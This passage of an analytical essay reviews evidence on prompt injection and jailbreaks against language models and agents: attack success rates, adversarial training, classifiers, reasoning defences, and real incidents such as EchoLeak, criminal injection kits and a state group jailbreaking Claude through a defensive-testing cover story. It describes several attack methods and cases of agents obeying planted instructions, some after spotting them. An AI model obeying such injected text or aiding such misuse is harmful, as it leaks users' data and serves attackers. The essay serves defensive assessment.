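The attempts are probably not independent, though, so the true figure could be lower or higher. It would be lower if the successes were concentrated in a few vulnerable scenarios. If attacks on one scenario in ten succeeded 5% of the time and attacks on the rest never did, the average would still be 0.5%, but someone who made 100 attempts on a randomly chosen scenario would have only about a 10% chance of succeeding. The Arena's results for Opus look somewhat like this, since all the successes came from about a third of the scenarios.

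The figure would be higher for an attacker who learns, because they can test attacks on their own copy of an agent and send the victim only one that worked. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. For someone who already has such an attack, the success rate is therefore closer to 50% than 0.5%.

The total number of successful attacks in the Arena rose at a fairly steady rate for every model, with no sign that attackers were running out of ideas. The total includes repeated successes on the same scenario, so its rise doesn't show that attackers were succeeding in more and more scenarios.

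### Training on known attacks

The most obvious response to a successful attack is to train the model on it. Nasr and colleagues found that this gave little protection when the training attacks were fixed in advance, as earlier image research had also found. A model trained on a fixed set of attacks can learn to recognise those attacks without learning to resist new ones. The adversarial training that worked on images kept generating new attacks during training.

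GPT-Red is closer to the version that worked. OpenAI used it to write injections during the training of GPT-5.6, and says that only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections work on the resulting model, GPT-5.6 Sol. One type of attack, which inserts fake reasoning, succeeded more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 and now succeeds less than 10% of the time. OpenAI also reports no loss of general ability and no increase in unnecessary refusals.

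These improvements are large, but tests against GPT-Red are a poor measure of them. GPT-Red finished its own training before it was used to train GPT-5.6, so the new model learned to resist an attacker that could no longer adapt. The attacker moved first, in the terms of the paper by Nasr and colleagues. OpenAI did use test environments that had played no part in training, which rules out simple memorisation of the scenarios but doesn't show how GPT-5.6 Sol would perform against a second GPT-Red trained specifically to beat it.

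In November 2026, researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology reported that a larger collection of attacks can produce a weaker defence. Zorz (2026) describes the experiment in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*. The researchers used two automated attackers on the same small model, Qwen3-4B. *PISmith* (2026) introduced one, which is trained with reinforcement learning against a particular defence, and the other is RL-Hammer.

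PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of 560 practice tasks and produced 7,132 working attacks. RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and produced 4,282. The researchers then trained one copy of the model on each collection and tested both copies with three attacks that neither had been trained on. The most successful of these worked on 47.5% of the test tasks against the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection, and on 27.5% against the other copy.

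The test was small. The percentages represent 19 and 11 tasks out of 40, and the researchers had chosen those 40 because simple attacks already worked on them. The same pattern appeared in three of the four setups they tried. The experiment shows that the number of attacks in a collection is a poor guide to how much protection they give. It doesn't show that adding attacks makes a model worse, because the two collections came from different tools and differed in more than size.

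The researchers attribute this to automated attackers reusing any trick that works, so the model trains on thousands of rewordings of the same few ideas. Both tools reward variety but measure it by wording. According to Zorz, RL-Hammer satisfied its variety check by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant text.

*Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) measured a similar narrowing in an attacker that trained against a changing defender. Framing a request as hypothetical accounted for 14.4% of the attacker's successes early in training and 63.2% towards the end. Over the same period, its successes rose from 541 to 5,616, so the attacker would have seemed to be getting much stronger to anyone who looked only at the total.

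An attacker that tries more varied techniques can find weaknesses that others miss. *AutoPI* (2026) describes one that works through 132 techniques. On AgentDojo, some of its successes against a Qwen model came from techniques that had not worked for any rival tool. Its successful injections were also shorter, with a median of 31 words, compared with 70 to 219 for three other tools. But 54 of its techniques never appeared in a successful attack, so variety alone isn't enough either.

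Zorz reports on a system called PIPETTE, which gives the attacker an extra reward for succeeding with a technique it hasn't used before and trains the agent to check whether each action serves the user's request. Standard attacks on the resulting agents succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average. Attackers that kept revising their injections for about 250 tries broke up to 10% of the 40 hard tasks. The agent built on Qwen3-4B completed slightly more ordinary tasks after training (64.95%, up from 61.86%), so its resistance didn't come from giving up whenever a document looked suspicious. This is one of the better results for training because the researchers reported results for both persistent attacks and ordinary work.

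### Classifier safeguards

Developers also use separate classifiers to check a model's inputs or outputs. These classifiers can be updated without retraining the model, and an attacker has to fool both the classifier and the model at once. Image researchers tried the same idea by adding detectors to image classifiers, but attackers learned to fool both together.

The filters that Nasr and colleagues tested had the same weakness. Many of the successful injections looked like routine office messages, such as notes about company procedure, so a filter strict enough to block them would also block real messages of that kind. In the AgentDojo tests, two of the filters already cut the share of ordinary tasks that the Gemini agent completed from 74% to 39%. The researchers still consider filters worth having because they stop careless attackers and are easy to add.

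A classifier that looks for dangerous knowledge in a chatbot's answers has a clearer target than a filter for injections. Anthropic relies on such safeguards to sell the same underlying model in two forms, which *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes. Fable has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone, while Mythos is for approved organisations working in those fields.

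This arrangement depends heavily on the safeguards, and outsiders have trouble judging how well they work. Soon after Anthropic released the earlier Fable 5 in June 2026, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken it with a prompt. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that the company denied it was a real jailbreak and pointed to its classifiers and extensive testing. The two sides disagreed about what counts as a jailbreak, and the same problem makes published success rates hard to compare. A company could settle such disputes more easily if it said beforehand what an attacker would have to obtain.

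### More reasoning at run time

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer or act. Longer reasoning might help a model notice that an instruction came from a web page, or that a story is a cover for a forbidden request. In 2025 Wojciech Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI reported that many attacks, though not all, became less successful when early reasoning models were allowed to use more computation, even without any training against those attacks.

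This would be an attractive defence, because operators could increase security by paying for more computation, which was not an option with image classifiers. But later evidence from agents is weaker. When Dziemian and colleagues reran the Arena's successful attacks, 30% worked on the version of Kimi K2 that reasons before acting and 35% on the version that doesn't. The comparison was slightly unfair to the reasoning version, because some of the attacks had been developed against it and none against the other. The real benefit could be larger than five percentage points, but this is only one pair of models.

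In the human contest reported by Nasr and colleagues, people attacked Gemini 2.5 Flash with and without reasoning in five scenarios where it had no added defence. Reasoning lowered the share of successful submissions in two scenarios, in one case from 28.8% to 10.7%, and raised it in the other three, in one case from 2.9% to 12.8%. Different people attacked each version with varying effort, so these figures are noisy, but they don't show that reasoning consistently protects the model.

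Reasoning also gives attackers something new to imitate. In the Arena, fake reasoning was the most successful of 27 strategies, with a success rate of 4.3% over nearly 14,000 attempts. This fits Ye and colleagues' finding that models treat text as their own reasoning when it sounds like it. But most of the Arena's models had reasoning turned off, so the contest doesn't show how well the strategy works on models that are reasoning.

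### Average-case and worst-case progress

Most of the evidence for improvement concerns the average attack. A defender cares more about the worst one, because attackers can share whatever works. For a given scenario, let *p*(*a*) be the chance that attack *a* succeeds:

average case = the mean of *p*(*a*) over the attacks that people tried

worst case = the highest *p*(*a*) among all attacks that someone could find with a given budget

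Suppose people try 1,000 different attacks, of which five always work and the rest never do. The average success rate is 0.5%. If the developer blocks four of the five, the average falls to 0.1%, but the worst case is still 100% because an attacker who finds the fifth will always succeed.

Average-case resistance to prompt injection has clearly improved. Anthropic's system card, or safety report, for Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) says the model had the best result so far on a Gray Swan benchmark for prompt injection. Of the attacks collected in Gray Swan's Arena, 16% succeeded against Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 45% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Part of that difference arises because Gray Swan chose some of the attacks for having beaten the older model. Gray Swan also gives developers the successful attacks on their own models, so later models may have been trained on similar ones.

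The remaining failures are mostly in indirect injection, where the attack arrives in text from third parties, and these attacks matter most for agents. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that, by OpenAI's figures, GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct injections and 97.13% of indirect ones. The failure rate for indirect injections was nearly 300 times the rate for direct ones. OpenAI had earlier described some of its indirect benchmarks as saturated once a model passed 97%. Attackers can still exploit a 3% failure rate even when a benchmark is no longer useful for comparing models.

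Progress against jailbreaks is less steady. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5, released in July, behaved about as well as its predecessor in multi-turn conversations. In September it reported that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. Safety instructions in the system prompt of Anthropic's own chatbot improved both models' behaviour, but customers who build on the models directly have to supply their own instructions.

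Averages for jailbreaks also depend heavily on how persistent the attacker is. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says that Beam, a model with public weights, refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests, averaged over turns and types of harm. An attacker can fine-tune the refusals away, so this average is a poor guide to the worst case. According to VentureBeat, the testing company Promptfoo jailbroke GPT-5.2 in 4.3% of its basic tests and 78.5% of tests that allowed several turns. VentureBeat also found that only one of three developers had published how attack success grew from 1 to 200 attempts.

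There is much less evidence about the worst case. People failed to break Claude Opus 4.5 in most of the Arena's scenarios, and persistent attackers broke PIPETTE's agents in at most 10% of hard cases. Older defences did much worse when Nasr and colleagues attacked them. But a failed attack may only mean that the attacker was weak, as Carlini and colleagues showed in 2023 when automated searches missed adversarial inputs already known to exist. The field is therefore repeating part of the old cycle, in which defences look strong until someone attacks them properly, but some developers now run strong attacks themselves before releasing a model.

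A convincing test of worst-case progress would begin after the developer had finished the model. Independent teams would learn how its defences work, then train new automated attackers and recruit skilled people to break it. They would report the share of scenarios broken at each level of effort, say after 100, 10,000 and 1,000,000 attempts. The same attackers would also have to break older models in nearly every scenario, so that failing against the new model would suggest better defences rather than weak attacks.

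If the curve for the new model levelled off well below 100%, and the curves for later models levelled off lower still, that would be good evidence of progress against the best attacks anyone can find. A large rise in the cost of the first success would also be progress, even if attackers eventually succeeded in every scenario, because many have limited budgets. In either case, the model would have to complete as many ordinary tasks as before, since an agent can avoid malicious emails by refusing to read any email. For jailbreaks, experts would also need to check whether the answers were accurate enough to use.

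## Are real attackers using these methods?

Nicholas Carlini, who spent years breaking image classifiers, showed a slide in a lecture at Berkeley that read "Despite several thousand papers on adversarial ML, there are basically no attacks". Vaudano's notes on the lecture, *The security of LLMs*, also record Carlini's test of whether security research matters, which is whether people who don't care about security have to change what they do because of it. By that test the field had achieved very little, and Carlini thought GPT-4 would have been identical if nobody had ever studied adversarial machine learning. In another talk, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, he called the familiar demonstration in which a classifier mistakes a cat for guacamole "not a real threat".

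He thought deployed language models changed this, because researchers who had been inventing attack scenarios could now study products that people used. He also expected agents to start acting in the world without human oversight. In his 2023 slides for *Computer security in the age of large language models*, he recalled thinking five years earlier that the research would improve safety in "some distant future", and said this was no longer the case.

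That is a reason to expect attacks, but it isn't evidence that they have happened. The "practical" attacks Carlini promised in the abstract for *Making Adversarial ML Practical* were ones that researchers had carried out on commercial models such as ChatGPT, and criminals might have no use for them.

### Why attackers seldom computed gradients

People in industry had noticed the same lack of attacks. At a research seminar in July 2022, some said that "real attackers guess". Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) followed this up in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples or gradient computations.

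The researchers then got data from a security company that uses deep learning to detect phishing websites. In July 2022, the detector could not confidently classify 9,000 pages, which experts had to sort by hand. Most of these pages were unlike anything in the training data. In a small sample of the rest, the researchers found evasion techniques that were decades old.

This evidence could miss good gradient attacks. Such an attack would aim to make the detector confidently judge a page harmless, and that page would never have reached the experts. On whether real attackers compute gradients, Apruzzese and colleagues conclude only that "we cannot prove it (yet)".

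Attackers normally choose the method that works with the least effort and money, which is a likely reason for the lack of gradient attacks. Researchers usually measure effort by the number of queries to the target, but this leaves out the attacker's own time. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector, the winning team used 320 queries but submitted its solution last. The third-place team used 608 queries and submitted first. Both relied on their knowledge of phishing. An attacker short of time might well prefer the third-place team's method. Of the 88 papers on adversarial machine learning that Apruzzese and colleagues found at four leading security conferences, only three gave any cost in dollars, and none counted human effort.

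Many deployed systems also give attackers little information or control. Facebook's spam detection has several layers that mix machine learning with other techniques, and it doesn't respond immediately. A spammer has to get past every layer and can't easily tell which one blocked a message. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) describes similar obstacles to attacking systems that monitor a network for intruders. Outsiders can't see the model's gradients or send it test queries, and the measurements the model uses depend on one another, so an attacker can't change each one freely.

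Chatbots remove most of these obstacles. Anyone can send one a message and read the reply at once, and an attack can be a few sentences of English. Users were sharing "Do Anything Now" prompts seven months before Zou and colleagues published GCG. Researchers who worked on jailbreaks were therefore studying something the public was already doing, unlike invisible changes to photographs. But most people who posted jailbreaks were probably curious or bored, so the popularity of jailbreaks is weak evidence of criminal use.

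### Demonstrations on live systems

Attacks on real products don't always come from real adversaries. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed supposedly real-world attacks on machine learning, drawn mainly from MITRE ATLAS, a public list of case studies. In some of them, academics had attacked a production system without malice, and it was unclear who else would want to attack it.

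Carlini showed that an attacker could cheaply poison a real training dataset. LAION, a collection of 5 billion images for training AI models, is a list of web addresses from which developers download the pictures. Some of the domain names had expired, so Carlini bought enough of them to control 0.01% of the collection, or about 500,000 images. He could have replaced them with anything he liked but chose not to, and no one is known to have used this weakness in an attack.

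Most of the attacks on agents that reached the press in July 2026 have the same limitation. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reported that four research teams had broken AI agents in about ten days. One team, from the security company Manifold Security, attacked Claude for Chrome, a browser extension that lets Anthropic's model act for the user. The extension required a click before running any of nine built-in tasks, but it didn't check that a person had clicked. Another extension could forge the click with six lines of code and have Claude read the user's email, documents and calendar. This happened silently if the user had turned on a mode that lets Claude act without asking.

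The victim would be the user, and the general remedy is to accept only clicks that come from a person. The attack that Manifold found needs no injected text and doesn't fool the model, so training Claude to resist prompt injection would not stop it. It is a confused deputy problem in ordinary software, though Constantin presents the four attacks as examples of one shared flaw.

### Disclosed vulnerabilities

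Better evidence comes from flaws with a CVE number, an identifier in a public catalogue of security vulnerabilities. EchoLeak, the flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, is CVE-2025-32711. An attacker could send an employee an ordinary-looking email containing instructions for Copilot. When the employee later asked Copilot about something related, it would retrieve the email along with internal files and follow the instructions. It would then put confidential text into the web address of an image, and loading the image would send that text to the attacker.

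The company that owned the files would have been the victim. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in 2025, so customers didn't have to install anything. It said no customers had been affected.

Hive Security lists others, including CVE-2025-54135, a flaw in the programming tool Cursor that could let injected text run code on a user's computer. In August 2026, The Hacker News' *Amazon Kiro Prompt Injection Can Exfiltrate Sensitive Data Through Kiro Powers* described a similar flaw in Amazon's coding agent. An attacker plants instructions in a project's files, and when a developer opens the project and sends the agent any message, the agent can leak sensitive data. Requiring the developer's approval before the agent contacts an unfamiliar address would block this attack, provided the developer reads the request.

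These disclosures show that products people rely on had exploitable flaws that vendors considered serious enough to fix, but not that anyone exploited the flaws before they were fixed. Researchers deliberately look for such flaws, so a growing list of disclosures may reflect more searching as well as more danger.

### Injected instructions on the web

For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses to find out what people other than researchers were doing. The addresses made up about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. The team looked for 3,963 phrases typical of injections, checked the matches, and confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in every million.

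Two services that scan for internet-connected machines supplied more examples, for a total of 15,387. The researchers sorted these by apparent aim, and the counts overlap because some examples have more than one.

| Apparent aim | Injections | Websites | Typical instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system | 8,894 | 1,864 | Produce random numbers or endless text |
| Protect personal data or copyright | 4,093 | 1,795 | Don't reuse this page or train on it |
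| Identify AI bots | 3,096 | 245 | Include a telltale word in the reply |
| Unclear | 2,632 | 121 | Drop the current task and do another |
| Improve someone's reputation | 1,521 | 139 | Write only a positive review |
| Steal data | 13 | 10 | Reveal the system prompt or a secret |

Of the 12,075 injections in the archive, 80.6% came from the website's own operator. Many targeted programs that copy pages in bulk, often to stop them from reusing the content or to spoil the data they collected. These operators are trying to control software that visits without permission, so they are quite unlike the attackers considered in most research on prompt injection. But 157 injections contained destructive commands, such as one to delete a database.

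Most of these injections don't work. Khodayari and colleagues picked 100 and asked 13 models to summarise the pages that contained them, presenting each page in four formats. The models obeyed the injection in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. Commercial models with private weights obeyed in 5 of 800 runs. Small open models obeyed most often, in 8% of runs where they received only the page's plain text. Plain text removes the clues that an instruction was hidden from human readers. In six cases a model pointed out the injection and followed it anyway.

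These figures probably understate what a capable attacker could do. The models only had to summarise a page and had no tools to misuse, and the injections were crude compared with those that contestants wrote for the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena. The search was also least likely to find the most careful attackers. It looked only for known English phrases, missed pages behind a login, and would miss a site that shows its injection only to AI agents.

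Google searched several editions of the same archive and published its findings in April 2026. It found mostly pranks, attempts to promote a business, advice on how to summarise a page, and attempts to keep AI agents away. One site tried to trap agents on a page that never finishes loading. The few injections aimed at stealing data looked like experiments by individual site owners, and Google saw no significant use of the advanced techniques that researchers had published in 2025. The injections it classed as malicious increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gave no counts, so the increase could amount to only a few pages.

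The security company Forcepoint also found no sophisticated, coordinated campaign, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, but it found the same templates on several domains and took this as a sign of organised tooling. Shared wording is weak evidence of that, because people also copy pranks and copyright notices from one another. In the larger study, 54 templates accounted for 95% of all injections, and one template, which instructs a model to repeat a fixed phrase forever, appeared on 1,018 websites.

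In July 2026, Zscaler, another security company, found websites with hidden text meant to manipulate AI agents into making cryptocurrency payments, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*. This looks more like crime than most of the text that Google found, because there is an obvious way to make money from it. The pages alone don't show that any agent has paid.

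### Hostile groups and criminal tools

*Russia-Aligned UAC-0099 Plants Nuclear Weapon Prompt in Malware to Disrupt AI Analysis* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes the clearest example of a hostile group attacking an AI system. The group put a prompt injection in a malicious script to interfere with defenders who use AI to analyse code. The planted text concerns nuclear weapons, presumably because a model with safety training may refuse to continue after reading it. The script would then go unexamined, leaving the organisation that relied on the analysis exposed. Unlike in a jailbreak, the attacker benefits when the model refuses. Defenders can limit the damage by treating a refusal as a warning and passing the file to a person.

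Unit 42, a research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, found another case earlier in 2026. The operators of a scam page hid text in it to persuade an AI system that reviews advertisements to approve the page. They had to get past the AI system to reach their intended victims, the people who would see the approved advertisement.

Both cases resemble the spam of 2004 more than the hijacked assistants in research papers. In each, a program stands between the attacker and a human target, and the attacker adds text to get past it. This may be the most natural first use of prompt injection for criminals, because it lets them continue a business they already have.

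Criminals are also preparing to attack assistants directly. The August 2026 article *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) is based on a more cautious July report by the security company Proofpoint, *Notes from Underground*. Proofpoint's researchers found tools on closed criminal forums that generate emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages containing injections. Subscriptions start at about $150 a month.

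The calendar tool is probably the most worrying. Its invitation appears in the victim's calendar even if they haven't accepted it, and the injection is disguised as the meeting's agenda. If the victim's AI assistant summarises the day's meetings, it reads an instruction to upload data to the attacker and then delete the evidence. Other tools seem less well made. One puts its instruction in a part of a PDF file that, as Proofpoint acknowledges, an agent may never process.

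Proofpoint had seen little use of these techniques against actual victims. Its researchers speculate that criminals have no strong reason to change their methods while deceiving people still works so well, but expect them to use these techniques more as companies deploy more AI applications. A tool on sale shows that someone expects customers, but not that anyone has bought it or that it works.

### Jailbreaks and models that don't refuse

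In many reported "AI attacks", the attacker uses an AI system as a tool rather than attacking it. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) describes a criminal who used a team of agents to steal login details from other organisations. The agents did what their operator intended. Such a case belongs in the history of adversarial examples only if the criminal first had to get past a model's safeguards.

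The companies that run the models can best judge how often attackers use these methods, because they can read the conversations. Google's threat researchers reported in January 2025 that hostile groups using its Gemini model had made only a few low-effort attempts to jailbreak it. The groups copied prompts from the internet or repeated a refused request with small changes, and the attempts failed. They mostly used Gemini for ordinary work such as research, translation and fixing code, which a model has little reason to refuse.

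In November 2025, Anthropic described a more serious case, in which a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state used Claude to attack about thirty organisations and broke into a small number of them. The operators told Claude that it was working for a legitimate security company on defensive tests, and divided the operation into steps that seemed harmless on their own. This jailbreak needed no optimised suffix. It relied on the same ambiguity that makes harmful requests hard to define, since security companies do ask for this kind of help.

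Neither report gives the share of misuse that required a jailbreak, so these cases show that some misuse requires one and some doesn't, but not which is more common. Companies also see only the misuse on their own services. Check Point Research found in early 2026 that criminals at every skill level were exploring open models they could run themselves, to avoid moderation, bans and monitoring. Some had installed "uncensored" versions, which need no jailbreak.

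Trellix, another security company, makes the same point about a criminal AI tool advertised on an underground forum. Each buyer runs a private copy, so no provider has a record of its use or an account to ban. If the most determined criminals move to such tools, a company's misuse reports will show fewer jailbreaks even if crime is rising. But commercial models are more capable than the ones criminals can run themselves, so the hardest operations may still depend on getting past the commercial models' safeguards.

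Some criminals have little interest in AI. Sophos found that only a limited number had added generative AI to their tools for deceiving people, although since January 2026 its researchers have seen more offers to hire specialists, including prompt engineers. A prompt engineer might write jailbreaks or might equally write better instructions for a model that already complies.

### Detection counts and missing data

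Security companies often publish counts of the threats they detect. In July 2026, for example, Palmer (2026) wrote in *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tools* that the security company ESET had seen a big rise in suspicious and malicious toolsets for AI. Such counts don't show how many people installed the tools, or whether any lost money or data. They can also rise because the company scanned more places or widened its definition of "suspicious". Security companies sell protection against the threats they count, so readers should check how a company arrived at a large number.

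False alarms can outnumber real cases. Khodayari and colleagues' phrase search produced 27,860 matches in the web archive, but 57% of them were not injections. Many pages that contain the words of an attack are tutorials or news stories about attacks. A company that published the raw count would have reported more than twice as many injections as the search had found.

For prompt injection, the most useful data would come from investigations of actual losses. Investigators would record who wrote the injected text, how the agent came to read it, what the agent did and who was harmed. They would need the agent's logs, which many operators may not keep. They would also need to know how many agents were in use and how much outside text those agents read, because ten thefts among a thousand agents would suggest a much higher risk than ten among a hundred million.

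For jailbreaks, AI companies could take a random sample of the accounts they ban for serious misuse and publish how many users were refused, how many got past a refusal, and how many never asked for anything the model would refuse. An outside expert could then judge whether an open model would have given the same help. Researchers could also examine the successful prompts for signs of automated search, which would directly answer Apruzzese and colleagues' question about gradients.
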